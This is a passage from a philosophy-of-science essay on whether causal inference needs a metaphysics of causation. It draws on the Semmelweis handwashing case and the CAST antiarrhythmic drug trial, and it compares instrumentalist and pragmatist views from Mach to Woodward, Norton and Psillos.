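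The day a woman arrived largely determined which clinic admitted her, since the students' clinic took patients on four days of the week and the midwives' clinic on three, so the assignment was a little like a coin toss. Some women knew the students' clinic's reputation and tried to avoid it, but differences between the patients seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his illness resembled childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that he and the students were carrying particles from corpses on their hands to the women they examined. The midwives, who worked in the other clinic, did no autopsies. In May he made everyone wash their hands after working on corpses in a solution of chlorinated lime, which he chose because it removed the smell. According to *Semmelweis, Ignaz Philipp*, an encyclopedia entry,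 deaths in his clinic fell from 12.24% to 2.38% in barely a month. In 1848 the two clinics each lost about 1.3% of their patients.

Semmelweis correctly predicted that handwashing would reduce deaths from the fever, but he was wrong about the mechanism. The fever is caused by bacteria, which chlorine kills, and corpses are only one source of the bacteria. Sinclair's biography *Semmelweis* (1909) sets out the reasoning that seemed to confirm the corpse theory. Deaths had fallen and nothing in the clinic had changed except the washing, so "cadaveric poison and that alone" was the cause.

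The facts support only part of this conclusion. If nothing else changed, the washing reduced deaths. But washing hands in chlorine removes or destroys many things besides matter from corpses, and the fall in deaths does not show which of them mattered. In a causal model, the arrow from washing to death would be well supported, but the variable between them would be a guess.

In October 1847 doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, washed with soap alone, and went on to the other patients. The corpse theory implied that this was safe, since nobody had touched a corpse, but eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. Semmelweis extended his theory to decaying matter from living bodies and required washing with chlorine between patients. He had correctly predicted the effect of chlorine washing after autopsies, but his mistake about the mechanism had led him to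 expect no benefit from it at other times.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. Heart attack survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off a fatal abnormal rhythm. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting to save lives.

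The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), a review of one of the drugs, the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave every patient the drugs, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, about three quarters of those who started. They therefore knew that the first step of the expected mechanism held for every patient in the comparison.

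They stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, and the trial's own report divides them by cause:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
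| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated. About a third of the additional deaths came from heart problems other than a disturbed rhythm, so the drugs cannot have done harm only by replacing one kind of irregular beat with a worse one.

CAST was a sound test of the drugs but not of the hypothesis that led doctors to prescribe them, and it does not show that extra beats are harmless. In Woodward's terms, giving the drug was not an intervention on the extra beats, because the drug affected survival by some other route. The extra beats might cause deaths, and the drugs might have prevented some of these while causing more in another way. Or the beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, as a barometer reading is a sign of low pressure, in which case suppressing them would never have helped.

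*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* reports that Jeremy Howick and other philosophers of medicine use the case to argue that statistical evidence is a better guide to treatment than reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that the usual account leaves out the drug companies, whose financial interests distorted the research, and concludes that the case is not sufficient grounds for preferring statistical evidence. This is a fair objection to the general ranking, but a plausible mechanism and a well-known correlation together still led doctors to a wrong prediction, which random assignment exposed.

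### How an experiment protects its result

The researchers found out that the drugs killed patients but did not find out how. Woodward argues that sound experiments in general have this advantage, because the experimenter's ignorance of the underlying physics does not undermine the result. To conclude that X affects Y, a researcher has to make sure that whatever changes X meets the conditions for an intervention, but does not need to know what happens between X and Y at the level of cells, molecules or particles.

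Randomisation provides much of this protection, because it also deals with confounders that nobody has thought of. The physics of heart muscle, whatever it is, was the same in both groups of CAST patients, so doctors don't have to re-examine old drug trials when physicists revise their account of matter.

The protection covers only the treatment as the researchers gave it and patients like those they enrolled. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) reports that the excess deaths have been attributed to scarred heart muscle and a persisting shortage of blood to the heart. Only 19% of the patients had had a procedure to widen a blocked artery, and only 19% had had a bypass operation. But guidelines came to warn against flecainide and similar drugs for nearly every kind of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, although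 nobody had relevant data. Both reviews call this a mistake. Without knowing why the drugs killed people, doctors had no good way to tell who else was at risk. They may have been right to be cautious, but the drug might have helped some of the patients who went without it.

### Not knowing the mechanism and not knowing the metaphysics

Both cases concern ignorance of the mechanism. Semmelweis's success shows that people can correctly predict what an action will do while holding a wrong theory of how it works, at least in the conditions where they try it. The eleven deaths in October show how the same theory can mislead them when conditions change. CAST shows that a mechanism can be plausible, and right in its first step, and still lead to a disastrous prediction.

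The two cases show much less about the effects of not knowing the metaphysics of causation. There was no agreed theory of causation in 1847, and there is none now, so correct prediction evidently doesn't require one. But neither case shows that a correct theory wouldn't have helped, because nobody in either case had one to try.

People can manage without knowing the mechanism only up to a point, so we can't use their success to argue that they can also manage without a metaphysics of causation. The doctors lacked a fact about flecainide and damaged hearts, which cardiologists can look for in the laboratory. Resolving the dispute between Lewis and Armstrong would not have revealed it, so the CAST deaths don't show that it is dangerous to prescribe drugs before philosophers have settled what causation is.

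This difference matters for the pragmatic defence, because an opponent can easily present problems caused by not knowing the mechanism as problems caused by not knowing the metaphysics. A mechanism consists of further causal steps, and each step raises the metaphysical question again. Someone who learns that bacteria pass from a doctor's hands to a patient's womb has a better causal model, but is no closer to knowing what makes any of its arrows true.

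### Whether the rival theories agree in practice

All the main theories of causation can accommodate the CAST results. A regularity theorist can say that patients of this kind die more often when they take the drugs. Lewis would say that some of the dead would have lived if they had taken the placebo. Armstrong would look for a law relating types, and a believer in powers would say that the drugs have a power to disturb damaged hearts. All of them would accept the count of 63 deaths on the drugs against 26 on the placebo and stop the treatment.

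The process theory fits this case less well. Flecainide works by blocking channels that let sodium into heart cells. If causes must transfer something to their effects, it is not obvious that blocking a flow causes anything. A strict defender of the theory may have to deny that the drug caused the deaths. They would surely still refuse to prescribe it, and would then need another word for the relation between prescribing the drug and the deaths. Medical advice would still involve that relation.

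The agreement arises partly because when a theory implies, say, that barometers cause storms, critics object and its author repairs it. The surviving theories have been fitted to the same familiar cases, most of which people judge by what would happen if somebody intervened. So premise 4 holds for developed theories but not for every possible theory. Hall's imaginary community, for example, has a theory of causation, but its members would make bad predictions.

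Theories of causation can also lead to different decisions in practice if people use them as rules for research. In 1847 nobody could identify what passed from a doctor's hands to a patient, so a doctor who accepted no cause without a physical process connecting it to the effect would have had little reason to wash, while one who cared only about whether deaths depended on washing would have started at once. Woodward suggests that people can often fruitfully treat claims about the ontology of causation as proposals about method. On this reading, process theorists recommend that researchers look for connecting processes. This is often good advice for finding out where else a result will hold, but bad advice if researchers treat it as a condition for acting.

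This gives Woodward a reply to anyone who denies that the theories agree. If two theories recommend different actions or ways of investigating, researchers can compare how well the recommendations work. If they recommend the same things, researchers do not have to choose between them. The reply is strong as far as action is concerned, but it leaves out another possible use of a theory, explaining why the methods succeed at all. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, asks for such an explanation.

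### Two meanings of "ontology"

Woodward distinguishes two senses of "ontology", the philosophical term for the study of what exists. In the first sense, a science's ontology is what it takes its objects to be, such as the variables and kinds of thing in its models. In the second, ontology is about what ultimately grounds causal claims, or makes them true. He thinks methodology needs an ontology only in the first sense.

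Researchers need to define a variable carefully before they can predict the effects of intervening on it. Suppose they want to know whether raising total cholesterol causes heart disease. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Raising LDL is harmful, while people with high HDL tend to have less heart disease. Two experimenters could each raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and get different results. Setting total cholesterol to a given level then has no single effect, and the researchers need to replace it with separate variables for LDL and HDL.

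The guidelines on flecainide may contain a similar error. Doctors applied a result about patients with recent heart attacks and many extra heartbeats to everyone with structural heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that the term "structural heart disease" covers very different conditions. Whether these patients belong to one kind for this purpose is a question about what a science takes its objects to be. A wrong answer affects who gets the drug.

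Critics of Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, complained that he gave no account of what makes causal claims true. He replied with a dialogue, *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics* (2014), in which he also questions how metaphysicians argue for such accounts. The two sides disagree partly about what an account of causation is for. Critics also find his definition of an intervention circular. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms, but a statistician can still use the definition as a checklist for judging trials.

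The two meanings are not always easy to separate. A causal model can include a variable for whether the gardener waters a plant, with the value 0 for not watering, and an arrow from that variable to the plant's survival. Philosophers who hold that an absence cannot cause anything may object to that arrow, which is a metaphysical objection to a modeling choice. The gardener can still test whether watering affects survival by watering only half of the plants.

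Woodward also makes some claims about what exists. Manola and Psillos describe his view as a minimal realism, on which causal relations exist independently of people's thoughts. He offers no deeper account of what these relations are. Popa, in a doctoral thesis, argues that three features of his account are metaphysical assumptions. Minimal realism certainly looks like such an assumption, and some philosophers who share his interest in usefulness reject it. Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, hold that causality is a tool for predicting, explaining and controlling the world rather than a relation that exists independently of how people investigate it.

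The pragmatic defence gives no reason to prefer one of these positions over another. A hospital that adopts handwashing because of a trial will have the same number of deaths whether its staff accept Woodward's realism or Shan and colleagues' view. So the defence does not depend on Woodward's metaphysics or on Armstrong's.

### Asking an oracle

To test the claim that causal methods do not need a metaphysical foundation, Woodward imagines an oracle that reveals the true metaphysics of causation and asks what a researcher could do with the answer.

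Suppose a cardiologist consults the oracle before CAST to learn whether flecainide will save her patients. The oracle says Armstrong was right and causal laws are relations between universals. She now knows that if flecainide prevents deaths, some such relation is responsible, but she still doesn't know whether it prevents them, how many patients to recruit, or which variables might be confounders. She would have had to run the same trial if the oracle had sided with Lewis.

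An oracle that answered questions about mechanisms would be much more useful to her. If it told her that the drug is dangerous to scarred heart muscle that is short of blood, she could immediately stop prescribing it to patients with that condition.

The thought experiment is less decisive if the oracle says that nothing makes nature regular, and that events have merely happened to follow a pattern so far. Armstrong thought that people who believe this have no good reason to expect the pattern to continue. If he was right, the oracle's answer matters to the cardiologist's work, because she should now be less confident that the results of any trial will hold next year.

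Humeans deny that the inference is any weaker on their view. Even if Armstrong was right, the answer would undermine every forecast from experience equally, so she would still have no better way to choose a drug than to run a trial. Necessary connections would not remove the worry either. If the oracle told her that a necessary connection had made flecainide dangerous to the patients in CAST, she could use this for the next patient only if the same connection applied to that patient. To find out whether it did, she would again have to rely on how similar patients had fared.

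## Instrumentalism about scientific models

Instrumentalism is the view that scientific models are tools for prediction and need not be true descriptions of what lies behind the observations. An engineer who held this view could use a theory of electrons to design a circuit without believing that electrons exist. A cardiologist who would run the same trial whatever an oracle told her about universals seems to treat causal models as tools too. If the pragmatic defence is a form of instrumentalism, it faces the objections that philosophers have raised for more than a century. Whether it is one depends on the version of instrumentalism, because people have used the word for quite different views.

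### Theories as summaries

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach thought that scientific laws save mental effort. Light bends when it passes from air into water. A ray that meets the surface at 30 degrees from the vertical continues at about 22 degrees, one at 45 degrees at about 32, and one at 60 degrees at about 41. Nobody needs to memorise a table of these pairs, because the sine of the first angle is always about 1.33 times the sine of the second. Mach thought that nature contains only the individual cases of refraction, and that the law is a compact way of reconstructing them.

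The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that a physical theory represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, but does not explain them. He thought that explaining appearances means describing the reality underneath them, so physicists who wanted explanations would first have to agree about what that reality is. The followers of Aristotle, Descartes and Newton had never agreed about it, but they could share one physics if they left explanation to metaphysics. Duhem's reasoning applies equally well to causation. Someone who gives the pragmatic defence leaves the metaphysics of causation aside so that followers of Lewis and Armstrong can share one method of analysing trials.

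Duhem was only partly an instrumentalist. He also believed that as a theory improves, the way it groups experimental laws comes to reflect real relations among things, although physicists could not prove this by their own methods.

### Dewey's tools of inquiry

The American philosopher John Dewey coined the word "instrumentalism", but he meant something different by it than instrumentalism about scientific models, as Henne (2023) explains in *John Dewey*. Dewey saw knowing as something people do to solve a problem. He opposed what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, on which knowing is like looking at a finished scene without touching it.

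Henne illustrates his view with a doctor whose patient has jaundice and has just returned from Angola. The idea that the patient has malaria directs the doctor to order a blood test. Dewey held that during the inquiry the doctor should judge such an idea by how well it helps to solve the problem, and not call it true or false. The judgment that ends the inquiry can be true, by which he meant roughly that the inquiry has given good grounds for asserting it.

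Mach and Duhem applied their instrumentalism to some scientific hypotheses, such as those about things nobody can observe, whereas Dewey applied his to all thinking. The distinction between observable and unobservable hardly matters to Dewey's view, and he could accept that atoms are real. Bertrand Russell sometimes read him as judging ideas by whether they serve people's practical or personal ends. Dewey replied that this reading confused two of his claims, one about how propositions help people gain knowledge and the other about how knowledge, once gained, enriches their lives.

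### Friedman's billiard player

The American economist Milton Friedman defended a different kind of instrumentalism in economics. Critics had complained that managers do not make the calculations economists attribute to them. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he answered that economists should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player estimates the angles by eye, calculates the paths of the balls from mathematical formulas, and strikes accordingly. Nobody believes that players do this, but the hypothesis works because anyone who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman thought that firms that strayed far from maximising their profits would similarly tend to go out of business.

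Suppose someone replaces the cloth on a billiard table with a slower one and tells the player exactly how much slower it is. A player who calculates each shot would adjust at once, while one who relies on trained habit would leave the first few shots short. The two hypotheses about the player predict the same shots on the old cloth but different ones just after the change.

Friedman's standard covers such cases, because he wanted economists to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, including changes of policy. But economists need to know in advance whether a model will still predict well after a change, and they can't learn this from its predictions about the old circumstances. In Lehtinen's retelling of a comparison by Daniel Hausman, a car owner can leave the hood closed while the car runs smoothly, but may have to look inside once it stops. Similarly, someone who knows that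 billiard players rely on habit has reason to expect the model to predict less well when the table has a new cloth. Lucas likewise criticized economic models for assuming that people's expectations would stay the same.

### Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism

Bas van Fraassen, a critic of Armstrong's account of laws, proposed a more cautious view in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. According to his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", and a person who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, whether or not anyone ever observes them.

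Van Fraassen takes theories literally, unlike instrumentalists who deny that theories make claims at all. John Norton notes in a draft chapter on van Fraassen's view that this literal reading separates it from earlier kinds of empiricism. The statement that electrons exist is either true or false, but a physicist can use a theory about electrons without forming an opinion on whether they exist.

Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, place this aim between two others. Realists say science aims at the truth about everything, including electrons. The other aim is only to find theories that match what people actually observe. Monton and van Fraassen reject this second aim because it would give scientists no reason to do an experiment that produces something nobody has seen before.

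### Counting the results of interventions

The numbers in the kidney stone table fit two causal models, one with a confounder and one with a mediator, that imply opposite treatment choices. If models are judged only by their observational predictions, the two are equally good. Someone who defends causal models as useful therefore cannot rely on that kind of instrumentalism and has to count predictions about interventions as well.

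An instrumentalist can accept that there is a useful difference between two models that fit the existing records equally well but predict different effects of an intervention. If a hospital gives every patient the same treatment, the new records are observations like any other, and they can count against one of the models. Friedman's standard of predictive accuracy covers such results. So does van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy, since a model that gets them wrong is wrong about observable events. The difference between the models is irrelevant only to an instrumentalist who just wants a summary of the existing records.

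### Interventions that nobody performs

A causal model yields a prediction for every possible intervention on its variables, but researchers will carry out hardly any of these interventions. In a model with ten variables that each have two possible values, a modeller can leave each variable alone or set it to either value, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. All but one of them are interventions. With twenty such variables, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

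Even a single decision involves predicting the effects of an intervention that nobody performs. A doctor choosing between two operations compares what would happen with each, then performs one. Her choice depends partly on a prediction about the other operation, and nothing that happens to this patient can show whether that prediction was right. If a model succeeds only by matching actual events, its prediction about the operation she didn't perform can neither succeed nor fail.

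Trusting a tool in untried cases means making a claim about what would happen in them. To trust a ladder, for example, is to expect that it would hold if one climbed it, even if one then decides to stay on the ground.

### Ladyman's objection to van Fraassen

In *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000), James Ladyman raised a similar difficulty for constructive empiricism itself. His objection concerns modality, meaning what is possible, what is necessary and what would have happened in other circumstances. Van Fraassen, an empiricist, does not want to believe in objective modal facts, and he holds that causal and modal talk describes "features of our models, not features of the world". Yet his account of science depends on the word "observable", which seems to be about what people could observe. Phobos, a moon of Mars, is observable because anyone close enough would see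 it.

Monton and van Fraassen reconstruct a major part of the argument, which in shortened form is:

1. Counterfactuals are not objectively true or false.
2. Whether something is observable is an objective matter.
3. If something is observable, it follows that people would observe it if they met it in suitable circumstances.
4. Whatever follows from an objective truth is itself objectively true.
5. So some counterfactuals are objectively true, which contradicts premise 1.

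They reply that a counterfactual is true or false only relative to what the speaker holds fixed. "If you had looked in that drawer, you would have seen the letter" is true because the letter is in the drawer and the speaker takes ordinary facts about light and vision for granted. A man asked whether a bomb would have exploded if he had pulled the pin might say no, because he would have disarmed it first, but the questioner was probably holding fixed that the bomb was live. On this account, "observable" implies a counterfactual only in a context that supplies the missing facts. That implication is too weak to make the counterfactual objectively true, so premise 4 fails.

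They also argue that being observable is an ordinary property, despite the ending "-able". Van Fraassen once had a neighbour who studied which gun flashes are visible at night within rifle range. The results would have listed the duration and intensity of a flash, and conditions such as humidity and surrounding light. A flash can have all the right properties and still go unseen because nobody is looking. The researcher could therefore say which flashes are visible without mentioning other possible worlds.

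The bomb example connects this reply to causal models. Someone who finds the pin pulled, and knows how careful the man is, should infer that the bomb was disarmed. This observational prediction and the man's answer both depend on the link between his caution and the pin. The intervention do(pin = pulled) cuts that link, so the bomb is still live and explodes. An interventional prediction therefore comes with instructions about what to hold fixed, and van Fraassen can treat its truth as relative to them.

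Van Fraassen has difficulty saying which generalisations people should hold fixed. Monton and van Fraassen speak of "well-selected" ones. In the umbrella diary, for example, people should hold fixed how jams depend on rain, but not how often jams and umbrellas occur together. Van Fraassen can recommend the generalisations that have survived interventions so far. Their survival is good evidence, but someone who relies on it expects them to survive the next intervention too, or the one that the doctor considers and rejects.

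Ladyman also asked why scientists who care only about actual events would create laboratory conditions that had never occurred before and never would again. Monton and van Fraassen answer that doing the experiment makes its result actual. The result may also count against a rival theory or rule out hypotheses about what happens outside the laboratory. This is a good answer for experiments that people perform, but it does not cover the options they reject.

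Monton and van Fraassen add that even if Ladyman were right, a person could accept both constructive empiricism and objective modality. Ladyman (2004) replies in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Metaphysics* that objective modality may still be incompatible with the wider empiricism behind van Fraassen's view of science. *Can Modal Agnosticism Save Constructive Empiricism?*, an article in a student journal, accepts that constructive empiricists need objective modality to distinguish the observable from the unobservable, and proposes agnosticism about modality as a solution.

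Users of causal models can also be agnostic, but only up to a point. A doctor can suspend judgment about what makes it true that more patients would die if they took flecainide. But if she suspends judgment about whether more would die, she has no reason to withhold the drug. The pragmatic defence requires only the first kind of agnosticism, and it fails if its users also suspend judgment about the claim itself.

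### Pragmatism without the denial of truth

Like instrumentalists, pragmatists judge ideas by their use, but they need not deny that useful models are true. Woodward (2020), in *Sketch of some themes for a pragmatist philosophy of science*, takes up Dewey's rejection of spectator theories and is sceptical about reading scientific representations too literally. For example, a graph of a gas grill can correctly show which variables respond to which others even though its arrows don't resemble anything in the grill.

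In *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, Woodward says that for a model to explain anything, the parts that have to be at least approximately true are its claims about how some variables depend on others and the values the modeller feeds into them. Newton's law of gravitation describes very accurately how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them, as long as gravity is weak and the distance is not too short. So for Woodward, the law can explain the motion of the planets even if physicists no longer accept Newton's picture of what gravity is.

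But he rejects "as if" explanations. If some cheese disappeared as if a mouse ate it, but no mouse did, then the mouse does not explain the disappearance. The mouse hypothesis does not help prevent the next disappearance either, since a mousetrap will not stop a child who has been taking the cheese. Friedman's hypothesis about the billiard player fails in the same way once someone changes the cloth.

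Woodward disagrees with van Fraassen about unobservable causes. Suppose that X and Y are correlated, that neither affects the other, and that researchers have ruled out every observable common cause. If they assume that the correlation has an explanation, they must accept an unobservable common cause. A constructive empiricist can reject that assumption and settle for a theory that describes the observable correlation correctly. Woodward also accepts what he calls "a kind of minimal modal realism", on which claims about what would happen under interventions can be true or close to true. The pragmatic defence requires such claims to be reliable guides to action, but leaves open whether their reliability consists in their truth.

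Healey (2021), in *A Pragmatist Perspective on Causation, Laws and Explanation*, explains the features of causal concepts by how people use them. On his view, laws matter mainly for knowledge and method, while causal concepts serve mainly to guide action. Causal claims can still be true. Healey thinks interventionist accounts clarify this role and show how causation at one level can be independent of causation at another. For example, a doctor can know that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing what it does to each molecule in the patient's arteries.

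In *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024), the statistician Joshua Loftus recommends that machine-learning researchers treat causal models as tools for hypothetical reasoning. He thinks that insisting on using only "correct" models discourages people from using causal models at all. An engineer designing the controls of a driverless car is right to use classical mechanics rather than quantum mechanics, even though classical mechanics is strictly false and quantum mechanics has survived every test.

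In Loftus's view, researchers who avoid causal models often leave the causal conclusions to their readers. He cites a review of the observational studies that four leading medical journals published in 2010. Of these studies, 56% recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those that did so called for a randomised trial to confirm the result. A researcher who wants to recommend a practice should state the causal assumptions behind the recommendation, so that others can criticise them.

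Critics can also refute a causal model in more ways than a purely predictive one. If an experimenter changes X and Y stays the same, the result counts against a model with an arrow from X to Y, but not against one that merely forecasts Y from X, since that model implies nothing about changing X. Loftus considers this an advantage of causal models, and this separates his view from the strict instrumentalism on which theories are neither true nor false, and so can be unsuitable for a task but not refuted.

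Loftus reconciles treating models as tools with treating them as refutable claims by borrowing a distinction from the statistician John Tukey. A conclusion should rest on enough evidence to last, whereas a decision lets people act on a choice that they can revise later. A researcher can therefore decide to use a causal model without concluding that it is true. This fits much medical practice, where doctors have to treat patients before the evidence is complete.

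### Reiss's defence of instrumentalism in economics

The philosopher Julian Reiss goes further than the pragmatists. In *Idealization and the Aims of Economics* (2012), he observes that all models are false and thinks this is hard to reconcile with the aim of truth, even partial or approximate truth. He prefers instrumentalism for three reasons: truth is redundant once a model is useful, there is "something disturbing about causal structure", and it is better to do what one can than to pursue unattainable aims.

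The economist Jacob Marschak, whom Reiss cites, pointed out in 1953 that people can often make good decisions without knowing the full structure behind their data. Suppose a firm pays a tax of $20 on each unit it sells. By trying different levels of output, it has learned that selling q units brings a profit of 80q − q² dollars. It earns the most, $1,600, by selling 40 units. The 80 is 100 minus the tax, but the firm does not need to know this while the tax stays the same.

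If the government raises the tax to $40, the profit becomes 60q − q². The firm does best by selling 30 units, for a profit of $900. If it keeps using the old formula and sells 40, it earns only $800. The firm needs to know how the tax enters the formula, but it still does not need a complete account of its customers or its costs.

The example supports Reiss's advice to do what one can more than it supports the claim that truth is redundant. The old formula left out the tax, but the firm could use it because it was right about how profit would respond to a change in output. Reiss could answer that "true" then means no more than "useful for predicting the effects of changing output". He and Woodward would hardly disagree for this purpose, but a firm cannot simply observe usefulness in that sense. It has to judge from records of past success whether the formula will hold for an output it has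 not tried.

In a later paper, Reiss argues that the ideas of the classical pragmatists fit economics particularly well. These ideas also fit the pragmatic defence better than the older forms of instrumentalism, because a pragmatist can accept that a model is true about what would happen under an intervention.

The table compares what each view implies for users of causal models. Mach, Duhem, Dewey and van Fraassen wrote about theories or ideas in general, so their rows extend their views to causal models.

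| View | What a causal model is for | What counts as success | What its user has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach and Duhem | Summarising observations and experimental laws | An accurate summary with few principles | That the summary is accurate |
| Dewey | Directing an inquiry | Solving the problem that began the inquiry | That the inquiry gives good grounds for its conclusion |
| Friedman | Predicting, including the consequences of changes | Accurate predictions, however unrealistic the assumptions | That the predictions will hold, but not that the assumptions are true |
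| Van Fraassen | Representing observable events | Truth about all actual observable events, including the results of interventions people perform | That the model is right about observable events, but nothing about unobservable ones |
| Reiss | Serving the purposes of the people who use it | Usefulness | That the model is useful, but not that it is true |
| Loftus | Reasoning about hypothetical changes | Usefulness for a stated purpose | That the model is good enough to use for now |
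| The pragmatic defence | Predicting the effects of actions | Predictions that hold when people intervene | That the outcome would respond to the action as predicted, but no theory of what makes this so |
| Woodward | Explaining and controlling what happens | Approximate truth about what depends on what, within some range of conditions | That the dependence is real, but no deeper account of it |

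## Whether the success of causal models needs a metaphysical explanation

Woodward holds that causal relations are real but offers no deeper account of what they are. Many philosophers think he should, and their objections also apply to the pragmatic defence, which says even less about what causation is. Some say his definition of causation is circular. Psillos asks what makes a claim about an experiment true if nobody performs the experiment. Papineau thinks we need a theory of causation to explain why causal methods succeed. Any of these objections might show that people shouldn't rely on causal models, or only that the philosophy of causation is unfinished.

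### Defining causes by interventions

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. But an intervention on X has to cause a change in X, and the other conditions for an intervention are also stated in causal terms, so the account doesn't define "cause" in non-causal terms.

Woodward gives two replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that to decide whether a change in X counts as an intervention, a researcher needs to know what produced the change and whether it could affect Y by another route, but not whether X affects Y. If researchers had to know that beforehand, nobody could learn about causes from experiments. The second is that an empty definition could not conflict with rival theories, and his does. Suppose gravity had turned out to act with nothing passing between the sun and the earth. On Woodward's account the sun would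 still affect the earth, because moving the sun would change the earth's path, but on a theory that requires a connecting process it would not.

*Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020), a doctoral thesis on manipulation and causation, argues that the account still fails as a definition. Some good definitions use the word they define. For example, a person's ancestors are the person's parents and the parents of any ancestor, so the definition starts from the parents. Woodward's definition has no starting point. Under it, a coin toss causes patients to take a drug only because some intervention on the toss would change who takes it. That intervention is a cause only because of what a further intervention would do, and so on without end.

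Woodward sometimes describes his aim as tracing the connections among a circle of concepts that includes cause, law, explanation and intervention. Strandin answers that this helps only people who already understand some of the concepts. Someone who learns that a strang contains at least four bobels, and that a bobel is at most a fifth of a strang, still does not know what either is.

Strandin's most damaging argument is that Woodward's definition does not single out one relation. Two people could agree about every correlation while one thinks that smoking causes cancer and the other thinks that nothing causes anything. The second can accept the definition in full. Interventions are causes, so a world without causes has no interventions, and by the definition nothing in it causes anything. The argument assumes that a possible intervention must already have a place in the world's causal structure.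 Woodward could add a rule that every variable has a possible intervention, but Strandin points out that the rule would build a vast network of causes into the theory from the start.

This leaves a rule for drawing conclusions. If Z is an intervention on X with respect to Y, then X causes Y exactly when the probabilities of Y depend on Z, except where effects along different routes cancel out. Strandin thinks this rule holds whatever causation is, and that it helps to explain how people learn about causes by manipulating things. He calls his account a theory of intervention, not of causation.

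A trial needs only this rule. In CAST, random assignment was an intervention on who took the drugs, and deaths depended on the assignment, so the drugs caused deaths. But the missing starting point has a practical counterpart, because nobody can establish by experiment every causal fact that an experiment relies on. The CAST researchers had to believe that assigning a patient to a drug led the patient to take it. They could have checked by counting leftover tablets, but then they would have needed beliefs about how bottles become empty. At some point researchers have to rely on causal beliefs that nobody seriously doubts, and this gives a doctor no particular reason to distrust the result about flecainide.

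### Norton's pared-down interventionism

Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, tries to remove the circularity in interventionism by making the theory less ambitious. He is sceptical of causal metaphysics in general, and argues that it faces a dilemma. Requiring a science to fit the pattern of cause and effect either restricts the claims about the world that the science can include or does not.

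Norton thinks the historical record rules out any causal principle that restricts what scientific theories can say. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through a vacuum, yet his theory of gravity became the standard example of such action. Nineteenth-century writers such as Laplace identified causation with determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes a single future. Quantum theory then offered only probabilities. Many philosophers now say that causes change the probabilities of their effects, but Norton points to physical theories that allow several futures without assigning them probabilities.

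Norton concludes that causal metaphysics adds no facts to what scientists discover. By Ohm's law, the voltage across a wire equals the current times the resistance. Calling the voltage the cause of the current helps people think about the law but adds nothing to it. He compares this to florists dividing plants into flowers and weeds, a useful division with no deeper basis in botany. Unlike Hume, he accepts that scientists have discovered real connections between things, but he denies that there is a further fact about whether those connections are causal.

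Norton likes interventionism because it uses the word "cause" to mark connections people can exploit. In his version, an intervention is something people already understand from acting, such as throwing a switch, and it need not be a cause. The causal process is the spread of that change through a network of dependencies, here from the switch through the circuit to the lamp. The account is no longer circular because it describes interventions without using the word "cause". Norton leaves it to psychologists and neuroscientists to explain what happens when a person decides to throw a switch.

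This removes the circularity, but the placebo effect shows why Woodward made his conditions so complicated. To say that a useless pill did nothing for a patient who recovered, Norton has to know that the change spread through the patient's expectations and not through the drug. So he still needs to know what depends on what. He can accept this, because he thinks scientists find out such things and does not mind whether anyone calls them causal. He also accepts that his version covers only things people can manipulate and is about human beings.

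Strandin keeps Woodward's conditions without the definition, whereas Norton drops the conditions and uses a simple definition. A researcher planning a trial should side with Strandin, because the conditions show what could go wrong. Neither position gives the researcher a reason not to run the trial. The circularity objection therefore succeeds against interventionism as an account of what causation is, but hardly affects its use in research.

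### Experiments that nobody performs

Stathis Psillos has asked what makes a claim about an unperformed experiment true. A diary entry may be evidence that it rained last Tuesday, but the rain makes the claim true. Suppose we claim that a patient in the placebo group of CAST would have died if she had taken flecainide. She didn't take it, so there is no event, like the rain, to make the claim true. Psillos thinks laws of nature are needed to make it true. Her condition, the drug and the laws would together determine what would have happened. If he is right, Woodward's account depends on laws, although Woodward wanted to use invariance for much of what philosophers had used laws to explain.

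Interventionists reply that researchers test claims about what would have happened as they test other scientific claims. CAST assigned patients to the drugs or placebo at random, so the 8.3% death rate among those who took the drugs is a fair guide to what would have happened to the 743 on placebo. The best estimate is that about 62 of those 743 would have died if they had taken the drugs, compared with the 26 who died on placebo. The researchers could not say which patients would have died, but they had good evidence for the total. They also did not need a law about flecainide that holds without exception, and there probably isn't one.

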